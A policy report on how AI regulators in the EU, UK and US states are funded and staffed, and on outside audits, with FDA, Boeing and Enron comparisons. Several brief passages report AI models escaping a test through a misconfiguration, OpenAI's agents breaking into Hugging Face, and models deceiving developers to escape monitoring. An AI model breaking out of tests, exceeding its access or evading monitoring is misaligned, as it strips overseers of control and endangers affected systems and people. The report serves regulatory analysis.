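The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged companies for reviewing new drugs since 1992. Reviews had been slow because the agency lacked staff, and companies agreed to pay in return for deadlines for those reviews. An application with clinical data now costs more than $4 million, and companies also pay a yearly charge for drugs on sale. Fees cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of the FDA's human-drug programme.

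The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from more than two years to roughly half that during the 1990s, although the FDA introduced other reforms in the same period. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons.

The evidence on safety is less reassuring. Congress's audit office found that safety problems led companies to withdraw 5.3 percent of the new drugs approved between 1993 and 2000, compared with 3.1 percent of those approved in the previous eight years. These percentages represent few drugs, so the difference could be due to chance. Also in 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data.

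Industry's influence is clearest in the rules on how the FDA may spend the fees. The agency negotiates its fees and performance goals with drug companies every five years, and Congress then votes on the result. For the first decade, the FDA could spend the fees on reviewing applications but not on monitoring drugs already on sale. Companies got this outcome without bribes or threats, by paying for faster decisions that the agency then hired people to make.

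Drug companies want a well-staffed FDA because they can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. A frontier developer can release a model in the EU or New York without waiting for approval, so an understaffed regulator doesn't delay its releases, and the developer has little reason to support a larger fee. A law that required approval before release would change that, but developers would then press for short deadlines, and a regulator funded by their fees might find it hard to refuse.

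An AI law could copy a partial safeguard from American law. The FDA can collect the fees only if Congress continues to provide a minimum amount from taxes, which stops politicians from leaving the agency entirely dependent on industry. An AI law could also let the regulator spend its fees on both investigations and reading documents.

### National authorities in the EU

The funding shortage looks most severe among national authorities, which supervise most of the products that companies build with AI models. The AI Act requires member states to give these authorities adequate money and staff but sets no minimum.

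Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, said in 2025 that "most member states are almost broke," according to PYMNTS's *EU Member States Face Funding Shortages to Enforce AI Act*. He said governments already struggled to fund their data-protection agencies and were losing AI specialists to companies. He gave no budget figures, and "almost broke" exaggerates the position of countries such as Denmark and the Netherlands. But a government that has to cut hospital spending will find it hard to justify hiring AI evaluators.

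A shortage in one country can affect the others. If a hospital in a small member state found that a chatbot built on Larkfield's model gave dangerous answers, the national authority might lack anyone who could trace the fault to the model. Even a well-funded AI Office would then receive a weak report or none at all. An EU-wide fee on developers could pay for a shared team of specialists to help national authorities, which would cost less than 27 separate teams.

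### Is it money or political will?

The AI Office's funding problem looks mainly political. An annual cost of €40 million is tiny compared with the EU's yearly budget of well over €150 billion, and developers could easily afford it. The UK spends more than that on an institute that has no law to enforce.

Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, made this case in *Getting serious about AI rules* in December 2024 (Voss, 2024). He wrote that the AI Office had around 85 staff, of whom only about 30 worked specifically on implementing the Act. He also wrote that the Commission had promised 80 additional people for that work a year earlier, and he blamed the shortfall on the Commission's "lack of ambition". Zenner runs Voss's office, so their accounts aren't independent of each other.

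Voss also noted that the Commission had promised 200 people to enforce the Digital Services Act by the end of 2025. That law includes a fee and the AI Act doesn't, which suggests that dedicated funding makes it easier to build a team. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the Digital Services Act also took effect earlier and had strong political support.

The EU set its 2021–2027 budget before it adopted the AI Act, so extra posts for the AI Office usually mean fewer elsewhere in the Commission. Adding a fee would require Parliament and the member states to amend the Act. Most of the companies paying it would be American, so the US government would probably object, as it has to European taxes on digital services. A fee that only recovers costs is easier to defend than a tax, but that distinction may not matter much in a trade dispute.

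Those obstacles explain why the EU might avoid a fee, but not why it couldn't find €40 million in its existing budget for a law it describes as a priority. A lack of money is a more convincing explanation for national authorities in heavily indebted countries. Even with more money, neither the EU nor those authorities could immediately hire a full team, because developers pay the same specialists several times as much.

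## Why is it hard to hire the experts, and what has helped?

Higher pay at AI companies is the best-known obstacle to hiring AI experts, but regulators also lose candidates to slow procedures, citizenship rules and short contracts. In August 2026 the EU's AI Office had 71 people in the two units that enforce the rules for general-purpose models, about a third of the number Axel Voss, one of the AI Act's negotiators, had wanted by the end of 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute, which enforces no rules, grew faster by paying technical staff more than ordinary civil servants and by hiring foreigners. New York's regulator announced its first full-time hire just over three months before its law takes effect.

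### What the staff have to do

Much of the work begins with reading a company's own safety report. Suppose Larkfield had run its biological-weapons test and reported that the model gave useful help with only 5 percent of dangerous requests. A lawyer could check that the report covered everything the law requires. Someone who had run such tests would ask how many times the testers tried each request, because an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

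1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92 percent

Larkfield's figure could be accurate and still make the model look much safer than it is. A biologist would also have to judge whether the model's answers would help someone make a weapon, because a machine-learning engineer may not know.

If the AI Office doubts a report, it can test the model itself, but this takes engineers who can connect to the developer's systems, write the tests, run thousands of them and notice when a low score comes from a faulty test. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a recruitment notice from July, lists ten kinds of technology specialist, including people who try to break a model's safeguards, experts in computer chips, and social scientists who can design experiments on AI's effects on society. Hardly anyone has all these skills, so even one evaluation may need several people.

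Assessing security requires yet another background. In its first requests for information, the Commission asked how developers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A company can answer with a well-written security policy, and an official who has never attacked a computer system may find it convincing. But an investigator would have to examine the system, and know where mistakes usually occur, to find an error like the misconfiguration that let Anthropic's models out of a test in 2026.

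The engineers can't bring a case alone either. Even if they are certain that Larkfield's test was inadequate, the Commission has to show that it fell below the legal standard and that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Under the recruitment notice, legal officers need at least two or three years of relevant experience, depending on their degree, including hands-on work on investigations, audits or compliance.

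Some questions need engineers and lawyers at once. For example, Constantin reports that lawyers disagree over whether the AI Act covers the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Engineers might have to compare the tested model with one already on sale, and lawyers would have to decide how different the two must be to count as legally separate.

The Commission is also recruiting operations specialists and paralegals to track deadlines, organise evidence and spot contradictions in a company's answers. These jobs don't require rare skills, but if ten technical specialists each had to spend two days a week on them, the office would lose the equivalent of four full-time specialists.

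### How many people the AI Office has

The original plan was for the EU AI Office to have 140 employees, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?* (2024). Sixty already worked for the Commission, which hoped to fill the other 80 posts by the end of 2025. The office had more than 125 staff by autumn 2025 but missed its target of 160 for the end of that year. In spring 2026 Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that it had more than 140. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gives 145 at the end of July, about 20 more than ten months earlier.

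Some later reports give lower numbers that appear to be out of date. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* put the total at around 125 in October 2026. The European Commission's *European AI Office* web page gave the same figure in May 2026, after Virkkunen's office had begun using the higher one.

The total also includes people who don't work on enforcement, since some of the office's six units promote research in robotics, health and other fields. The two units relevant to enforcement are Regulation and Compliance (A2) and AI Safety (A3), which supervises the most advanced models. Soares, citing a Commission official, gives 34 people for A2 and 38 for A3, while Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined 71.

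Virkkunen said in spring that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In July, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36. Some people may have left, or trainees and temporary staff may have been counted differently. At either size, a few resignations would remove a noticeable share of the unit's expertise.

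The Commission expects to recruit about 40 more people for A2 and A3 during 2027. According to Soares, it had only proposed 38 extra posts, although AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described the expansion as already happening, with 38 extra staff who would begin monitoring companies. The jobs in the recruitment notice also depend on the 2027 budget. Bertuzzi's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (2025) reported that the office had earlier wanted 53 more people, partly because it was taking over enforcement work from national authorities.

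### Do 160 or 200 people sound right?

The two best-known targets cover different groups of staff, so it is easy to compare them with the wrong total.

| Number | Whom it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | All six units of the AI Office | July 2026 |
| 71 | Units A2 and A3 | August 2026 |
| About 111 | Units A2 and A3, if the Commission fills 40 new posts and nobody leaves | End of 2027 |
| At least 160 | Supervision of general-purpose models, as recommended by the think tank Pour Demain | By 2030 |
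| More than 200 | Units A2 and A3, as demanded by Voss | By the end of 2025 |

Voss's target was for A2 and A3, which would still have only a little over half of his number after the 2027 recruitment, though the office as a whole looks fairly close to it. Pour Demain's figure of 160 people, reported by Christoph, is harder to compare because A2 also works on the Act's other rules. The safety unit alone has less than a quarter of that number. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for strong enforcement, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement.

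Voss took his figure from the 200 staff promised for the Digital Services Act, so it is more a demand for equal treatment than an estimate of the work. As a rough calculation, suppose a contested case against one large developer occupies eight people for two years. Cases against OpenAI and Anthropic would then take 16 of the 71 enforcement staff. The other 55 would have to read the replies from more than 30 companies, supervise every other developer, write guidance and help national authorities. The office could manage two such cases, but five at once would take more than half the staff.

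Touzet therefore suggests focusing on the few companies with the most capable models. That makes sense while the office is small, but other companies would soon learn that the office wasn't reading their reports closely.

### Pay

According to Transformer, AI Office posts advertised in 2025 paid between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, while technical staff at leading developers could easily earn more than $1 million. EU staff pay little tax, but this narrows the gap only slightly at these salaries. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the Commission's rigid pay scales leave little room to offer more.

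The pay gap is smaller for many of the people a regulator needs. Most biologists, competition lawyers and university researchers don't have a million-dollar offer from a developer, and $120,000 is a good salary in academia. Some people accept less money for work they think is important. Simon Möller, who leads the AI Office's AI safety work under the head of unit, came from Google, and another member of the unit came from the UK's AI Security Institute.

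At least two members of the AI Office moved to the British institute in 2025. No government pays a million dollars a year, so the Commission would not have needed to match a developer's offer to keep them. Somewhat better pay, or one of the other things the institute offers, may have been enough. Raising the pay of 40 specialists by $100,000 each would cost $4 million a year, a small sum for the EU, but it would probably cause resentment among colleagues on the ordinary pay scale.

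### Months of waiting

Hiring at the AI Office takes several months, and candidates accept other jobs in the meantime, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stronger AI rules. The European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024) said in December that the Commission was still recruiting the technology specialists it had advertised for in March.

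Suppose each good candidate has a 10 percent chance each month of taking another job. After two months, 81 percent would still be available. After eight months, only 43 percent would be, and the most sought-after people would probably have left first. Slow hiring therefore lowers the quality of the people hired as well as delaying their arrival.

The 2026 notice shows why the process takes so long. Applicants had to register in the EU personnel selection office's database, fill in a separate form by 8 September, and then wait for a post to open. When one does, the Commission searches the forms for the best matches, who may have to take a multiple-choice test before or after an interview. Passing the test does not guarantee a job. A security expert with another offer would have to turn it down without knowing whether the Commission will have a post for her.

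Two senior positions stayed empty for much longer. One was head of the safety unit. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, relaying Politico, reports that the unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, so Lucilla Sioli, the director of the whole office, ran it as well. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse. He has a doctorate in neuroscience and had worked for years as an EU official on telecoms policy, roaming charges and technology funding, but he had no direct experience of AI safety. He may be a reasonable choice if technical colleagues advise him, because a unit that opens legal cases needs someone who can get decisions through the Commission. But if the Commission wanted a career official, it is hard to see why the search took a year and a half.

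The office also lacked a lead scientific adviser, whose job is to guide the evaluation of general-purpose models. Applications closed in December 2024, and the post was still vacant the following autumn. While the post was vacant, the office helped produce the Code of Practice and prepared its methods for evaluating models. Politis reported in August 2026 that Alessandro Abate, a professor at the University of Oxford, had taken the job.

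### Passports, languages and Brussels

The Commission normally hires only EU citizens. EU staff rules allow exceptions, but the 2026 notice doesn't include one, so American, Canadian and British evaluators cannot apply unless they also hold EU citizenship. The notice also requires thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory command of a second.

This excludes a large part of the field, because most frontier developers are in the United States and the largest government testing team is in London. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the European think tank Interface, told Transformer that very few AI specialists have European nationality. Many have moved to the United States for higher pay. Others prefer cities such as London, Paris or Amsterdam, where they can change jobs without moving house. Brussels has EU institutions and lobbyists, but few companies that train advanced models.

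Transformer also reports pressure to balance the 27 nationalities among the staff. Baneth doubts that any formal rule requires this and thinks it is an implicit political wish. A safety unit of 38 people is too small to reflect all 27 countries without turning down better candidates, though the wish is understandable in an institution that represents them.

Some restriction is reasonable because staff may see model weights, unpublished weaknesses and business secrets, and a government may worry about someone who owes loyalty to another state. But a security check on each person would address this more precisely than a general ban. Someone who only writes tests for published models would need much less checking than someone with access to the weights.

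### What the UK institute did differently

The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 150 staff by December 2024, according to Voss, and about 250 by August 2025. Around 90 of the 250 were technical, more than twice the entire staff of the AI Office's safety unit a year later.

The institute avoided several of the Commission's problems. It pays technical staff an allowance on top of the ordinary civil-service salary. In 2025 it advertised total pay of £65,000 to £145,000 (about $195,000), and at the highest level the allowance more than doubled the basic salary. British taxes would take nearly 40 percent of the £145,000, so London and Brussels differ less in take-home pay than in advertised pay. In its advertisements, the institute also says it can work with people of nearly all nationalities in many technical roles.

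Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, told Transformer that the government had freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy so that it could operate like a start-up. Early recruits included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Well-known researchers make it easier to hire others, because specialists want colleagues they can learn from.

No one can tell which of these advantages mattered most, because the institute had all of them from early on, along with strong political support and a large budget. London also has far more AI specialists than Brussels. Another government could copy the pay allowance in a year but would find the location harder to match.

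The institute's work is also easier to recruit for. Its researchers test models and publish results, while an AI Office specialist may spend months preparing evidence for a case and be unable to discuss it. Developers submit models to the institute voluntarily, so its staff don't have to force companies to cooperate or defend fines in court. If the UK gave it the power to do those things now, the institute would already have many of the engineers it needed but would have to hire investigators and litigators. Some researchers might also leave because they joined to do science.

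### New York and Washington

On 21 September 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time employee of DIGIT, the office that will administer New York's RAISE Act. The new deputy director, Marc Gilman, previously led compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). He is a technology lawyer who also teaches compliance at Fordham University's law school.

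New York Attorney General Letitia James chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office, to lead the AI enforcement unit she announced in November. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that hiring was under way. The unit will also help investigators elsewhere in the office and propose policy, so its staff won't spend all their time on frontier developers.

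Both of these first appointees have legal backgrounds, which suits an office that has to register companies and write procedures. From January, however, developers will send safety frameworks and quarterly risk assessments, and someone will have to judge whether the tests behind them were any good. The state's new research centre in Binghamton is supposed to help. New York can also start with violations that require little technical knowledge, such as a missing report. But if Larkfield filed a complete framework on time and then tested its model badly, the lawyers would need an expert to recognise the problem and explain it to a judge.

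The US federal government shows how quickly a hiring effort can be undone. From late 2023 the Biden administration made it easier for agencies to recruit AI specialists, and by mid-2024 it said they had hired more than 200. In February 2025 the Trump administration began dismissing recent recruits across the government because they were still on probation and so easier to remove. The press reported that many of the new AI specialists lost their jobs or left. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, also left that month.

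In December 2025 the same administration announced the US Tech Force, a plan to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two years at salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. They would mainly build and modernise government technology, so the programme does not replace specialists who test frontier models. But it suggests that the administration could fund and create technical posts when it wanted to. It may be harder to persuade people who saw colleagues dismissed in 2025 that a government job will last.

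### Which remedies are worth copying?

The best evidence is for special pay scales, though much of it comes from one institute that also made other changes. In an older American example, Congress freed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises financial markets, from the ordinary federal pay scale in 2002, after it had been losing lawyers, accountants and examiners. An AI regulator could offer higher pay only for a short list of specialist jobs, which would limit both the cost and the resentment.

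Fixed terms are harder to judge. A two-year post may appeal to a researcher who would never become a permanent civil servant, and it brings in people with recent experience. But the AI Office also needs some people to stay, because the Commission has up to ten years to finish a case. The Office's new contracts run for one year at first and cannot exceed six in total. An engineer who found the crucial evidence against Larkfield could leave, perhaps to work for Larkfield, before a court heard the appeal.

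EU law classifies these jobs as contract posts "for auxiliary tasks", even though the people who hold them will decide whether an AI model is dangerous. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain told Politico that the Commission needs secure contracts and direct channels of communication as well as competitive pay. Wout Schellaert, who had evaluated models for OpenAI as an outside contractor in 2023, joined the Commission in early 2025 and had left by July 2026. The reports don't include his reason for leaving, which may have had nothing to do with his contract.

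Secondments, in which an employer lends someone to a regulator, can be much faster than recruitment. EU member states already lend officials to the Commission, usually for up to four years, and continue to pay their salaries, but many member states have no AI specialists to lend. Regulators can also share staff with each other. The UK's main digital regulators plan secondments and joint skills programmes for 2026–27, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Sharing helps when one authority has an expert it needs only part of the time, but it doesn't increase the number of experts.

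Fellowships can bring in younger researchers or academics for a year or two. In the United States, a 1970 law lets federal agencies borrow people from universities and some non-profit organisations, but not from private companies. A fellow can write an evaluation or train permanent staff, but shouldn't be the only person who understands an important case. If a foundation pays the salaries, its views may influence which researchers reach the regulator.

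Faster hiring would probably cost the least. The Commission could test and interview candidates before it has a vacancy, then make an offer within weeks of receiving the money. It already keeps a database of applicants, but still leaves the test and interview until later. A small reserve of approved posts would also help, because the Commission could hire a good candidate who becomes available midyear without waiting for the next budget.

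These changes don't require a new AI Act. Under existing staff rules, the Commission could grant more exceptions to the citizenship rule, shorten its procedures and offer longer initial contracts. A higher pay scale would take longer because lawmakers would probably have to change those rules. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, has also called for the AI Office to have operational independence, which might let it make some of these decisions without following the usual practices of the much larger Commission.

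### Hiring from the companies being supervised

People from industry know things that outsiders can take months to discover. A former Larkfield engineer would know which internal system stores the test logs, who has to approve a release and whether a six-week test really takes six weeks. She might also remember a document that the company claims doesn't exist. With this knowledge, a regulator can make more precise requests for information, which are harder to evade.

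She may still have a financial interest in Larkfield's success. Developers pay much of their staff's income in shares, which can be difficult to sell when the company is private. Suppose she holds $2 million worth and expects a ban on Larkfield's model to reduce their value by 10 percent. Supporting the ban would cost her $200,000, more than a year's salary at the AI Office. Even if she ignored this, Larkfield's competitors would doubt that she treated all developers equally.

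Regulators usually handle conflicts of interest by making new employees sell their shares or stay out of cases that affect those shares. EU staff may not handle a matter in which a personal or financial interest could impair their independence, and the AI Office's recruitment notice says that its posts are subject to conflict-of-interest rules. US law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, with exceptions for small holdings. Personal ties, such as a friend or former manager at the company, are harder to regulate than shares, so a regulator should also keep people off cases against a recent employer for a fixed period.

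Recusal is workable in a large agency, but in a small one the person with the conflict may be the only expert on the subject. Experts may also share a former employer, because there are only a few frontier developers. If three of the AI Office's best security specialists had all worked at one company, the office would have trouble investigating that company. Hiring from several developers, universities and security firms reduces the risk that recusals leave a case without an expert.

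The prospect of a future job can influence an official as much as a past job. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who later joined law firms defending companies against the SEC had generally been tougher enforcers. A lawyer can impress a future employer by winning difficult cases. An AI evaluator might try to impress one by finding serious flaws, or might avoid annoying a company that could soon offer her a million dollars a year.

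Cooling-off rules are meant to prevent this by restricting the jobs officials can take after they leave. For two years after leaving, EU staff must report new jobs to the Commission, which can forbid or limit work that relates to their last three years of service and conflicts with its interests. In the United States, former officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter they handled personally.

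Very strict limits on working for developers after leaving the regulator would make recruitment harder. If a specialist could earn $800,000 more a year at a developer than at the AI Office, a two-year ban on working for any developer would cost her $1.6 million, more than twice what she would earn in six years on a Commission salary of $120,000. Many good candidates would refuse the job. A permanent ban on working on her own former cases, or a shorter ban on joining the companies she had investigated, would cost her much less. If the regulator wanted a wider restriction, it could pay her salary while the restriction lasted.

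The six-year limit makes this problem worse because it forces investigators to look for new jobs even if they want to stay, and frontier developers are among the most likely to hire them. Permanent posts would remove some of that pressure.

Outsiders can hardly check any of this at present. The Commission does not normally name junior officials, tportal reports, so the public doesn't know who most of the safety unit's investigators are or where they worked before. Anonymity protects them from lobbying and harassment while a case is open. The Commission could keep their names private and still publish how many have worked for each developer, how many have stepped aside from a case, and which companies former staff have joined.

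## Can outside auditors make up for a small regulator?

Outside auditors can do much of the routine checking that a small regulator has no staff for, provided the regulator can read their full reports, repeat some of their work and punish them for hiding problems. No law in force or due soon gives a regulator all three powers. Illinois will make large developers hire an auditor every year from 2028, but will receive only a redacted report. California has written rules for auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. The EU has appointed 60 scientists who can issue warnings about a model, but the AI Office decides whether to act on them.

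A regulator could need far fewer staff if private firms did the audits. Suppose an audit takes six specialists four months, or two years of one person's work. Auditing ten developers a year would then occupy 20 people. A regulator that left the audits to private firms and repeated one in five would need only four.

### Who chooses, who pays and who sees the report

| | Who chooses | Who pays | Access | Who sees the result | After a bad report |
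|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois' yearly audit, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Whatever the audit reasonably needs, under the developer's security rules | The developer; the state and the public get a redacted copy | The Attorney General can sue over the breach, but the finding itself carries no penalty |
| California's auditor register (AB 1405), from 2029 | Whoever orders the audit | Usually the company under audit | By contract | The company under audit | Nothing for the company; the state can strike off a bad auditor |
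| California's verification organisations (SB 813) | The developer, if it wants one | Usually the developer | By contract | By contract; the state gets a yearly report on methods | No sanction |
| EU scientific panel | The Commission | The Commission | Through the AI Office, which can refuse | The AI Office; the public sees opinions without confidential parts | The AI Office decides whether to use its powers |
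| Evaluators embedded in Anthropic and OpenAI | The company, unless it agrees otherwise | No law settles this | By agreement | By agreement | No legal sanction |

### Illinois: a compulsory audit with a redacted report

Illinois has the only AI law in the United States that requires an outside audit, according to DLA Piper (2026). Cooley (2026) sees it as a move from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must also have experience working with experts in frontier-model safety. But no state agency approves the developer's choice of auditor, and a developer can replace an auditor it found too strict.

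The developer can make the auditor read documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions protect secrets, but an auditor without notes will struggle to prove later what she saw.

In Larkfield's case, the auditor would check the company's records against its framework and find that the promised biological-weapons test was missing. Because the audit is yearly, she might not discover this until months after the release. A company whose framework promised no such test could pass, since the audit measures compliance with the law and the company's own framework, not the safety of the model.

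Larkfield would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It could remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. But the Act exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public-records requests, so lawmakers apparently expected officials to obtain some. The Attorney General could probably demand one during a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue, and those might be in the redacted material.

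### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. From 2029, under *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), auditors must join a public register before selling or conducting an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. They may not assess their own work or assign anyone who held a responsible job in the audited area at the client in the past 12 months.

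An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the client only until the audit ends, so someone could sign off on Larkfield's controls one day and start working there the next.

The auditor's report goes to the client and must list anything the auditor couldn't examine. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead, and their licensing board investigates complaints against them.

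The second law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. The state must also develop procedures for suspending them, for example over conflicts of interest. A developer's one legal reason to hire such an auditor is that, if someone sues over harm from its model, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. This also gives the developer a reason to look for an auditor likely to produce a favourable report.

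An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish minimum compliance standards and stricter safety standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Lawmakers dropped the commission, and an existing agency will instead identify standards with the help of working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

### The EU's scientific panel

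AI developers neither choose nor pay the experts on the EU's panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) gives members two-year terms, requires them to publish their interests and bars them from any job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence. Up to a fifth can come from outside the EU and its closest partner countries, so the panel can include American or British specialists whom the AI Office normally can't hire.

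If the panel needs information about Larkfield, a third of its members must authorise the request, and the AI Office can refuse it. A "qualified alert", the panel's formal warning of a systemic risk, needs a majority of the panel, 31 of its 60 members. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, test the model or request measures. It can delay the start of this period by asking for more evidence, and it can close the alert without acting.

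The Commission pays members only for tasks the AI Office requests. An expert who spends weeks investigating a danger on her own initiative gets travel expenses at most, which makes unwelcome warnings less likely.

So far the panel has mainly given advice. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from 25 November, says the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. It mentions no alert. Sixty part-time experts can help the AI Office ask better questions, but reading the answers is still weeks of work for someone.

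An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) argues that the Act's most demanding duties still depend on providers' own declarations, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice have promised to let outsiders evaluate their most advanced models, unless they search and find no qualified evaluator. That exception could matter a great deal because so few specialists are available.

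### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would match the commitment. An evaluator who works inside a developer can notice problems before a release, and one at Larkfield would have known that nobody had scheduled the missing test.

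Because the commitments are voluntary, each company can decide whom it admits, what they see and whether they may speak to a regulator. A company could also end the arrangement after a critical report without breaking any AI law. The external auditors that the White House wants developers to hire by 31 December have the same weakness. Anthropic's draft federal bill would make outside evaluation a legal duty.

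### Cheaper sources of evidence

A regulator can also learn about breaches from a developer's own staff. Illinois bars retaliation against staff who handle critical safety risks if they report a violation or a serious danger. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors each quarter. A director accused in a report doesn't receive it.

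Businesses that build on a model may notice faults that its developer missed or didn't disclose. The EU doesn't accept anonymous complaints from them, though Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the complaint and whistleblower tools have confidentiality measures. These measures offer less protection if only one customer could have known the facts in the complaint.

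Incident reports take the regulator little work because the developer writes them, but their usefulness depends heavily on what counts as an incident. In Illinois, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless it happened in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. No one was reported injured when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so under a law like Illinois', the developer could have argued that it had no duty to report the break-in.

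California, New York and Illinois will receive filings from many of the same developers, and comparing them could expose false statements. If Larkfield told California that its test was complete and told New York that it was still running, it would have misled at least one of them. The Illinois Act lets officials pass incident reports to the federal government and "appropriate State agencies", which seems to mean agencies in Illinois, and it doesn't mention other states. Attorneys general often investigate companies together under confidentiality agreements, so they could probably arrange an exchange, but explicit permission would make it clear that they can.

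### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on manufacturers' employees to check much of an aircraft's compliance with its safety rules. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion to do all this work itself. The FAA used to appoint many of these employees individually, but rules adopted in 2005 allowed manufacturers to choose and manage them. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees with these duties.

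The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single sensor. It contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

The checks had failed well before the crashes. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and called the result catastrophic. A House of Representatives investigation found that four Boeing employees with duties to the FAA knew about this and didn't tell the agency. Boeing later let MCAS move the tail's stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6, and key FAA engineers didn't know. By then the agency had delegated 79 of the plane's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the employees who did this work said they perceived potential undue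 pressure.

The FAA had delegated safety checks to manufacturers for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation alone doesn't explain the 737 MAX crashes. The people checking the MAX depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion, and the FAA knew too little about the design to notice what they had left out.

Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve each new representative at large manufacturers and by penalising managers who interfere with them. The FAA also took back the final safety certification of every new MAX, which it could do because it still had its own inspectors. It returned part of that work to Boeing only in September 2025. An expert panel found in 2024 that, despite the changes Congress had made, Boeing could still retaliate against its representatives through their pay.

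Embedded AI evaluators would resemble Boeing's representatives if the developer chose and managed them. Developers also often modify a model after testing it, much as Boeing changed MCAS, so an evaluator must know about later changes and have the right to test again.

### Company auditors before and after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits for years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, mostly consulting. Carl Bass, an accounting expert at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained, and Andersen stopped him from advising on Enron's accounts.

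At that time the big audit firms reviewed one another's work. Deloitte reviewed Andersen and gave it a clean report weeks after Enron's bankruptcy.

In 2002 Congress let companies keep paying their auditors but changed the rules. Independent directors, not managers, now hire the auditor of a listed company. Auditors may not sell most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and the partner in charge must change every five years. Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the largest audit firms every year and can fine them or bar them from the work. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee.

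The best evidence that inspection helps comes from a 2016 study by the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux. Some countries refused to let the board's inspectors in, so he compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies that were open to inspection with those that were not. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls.

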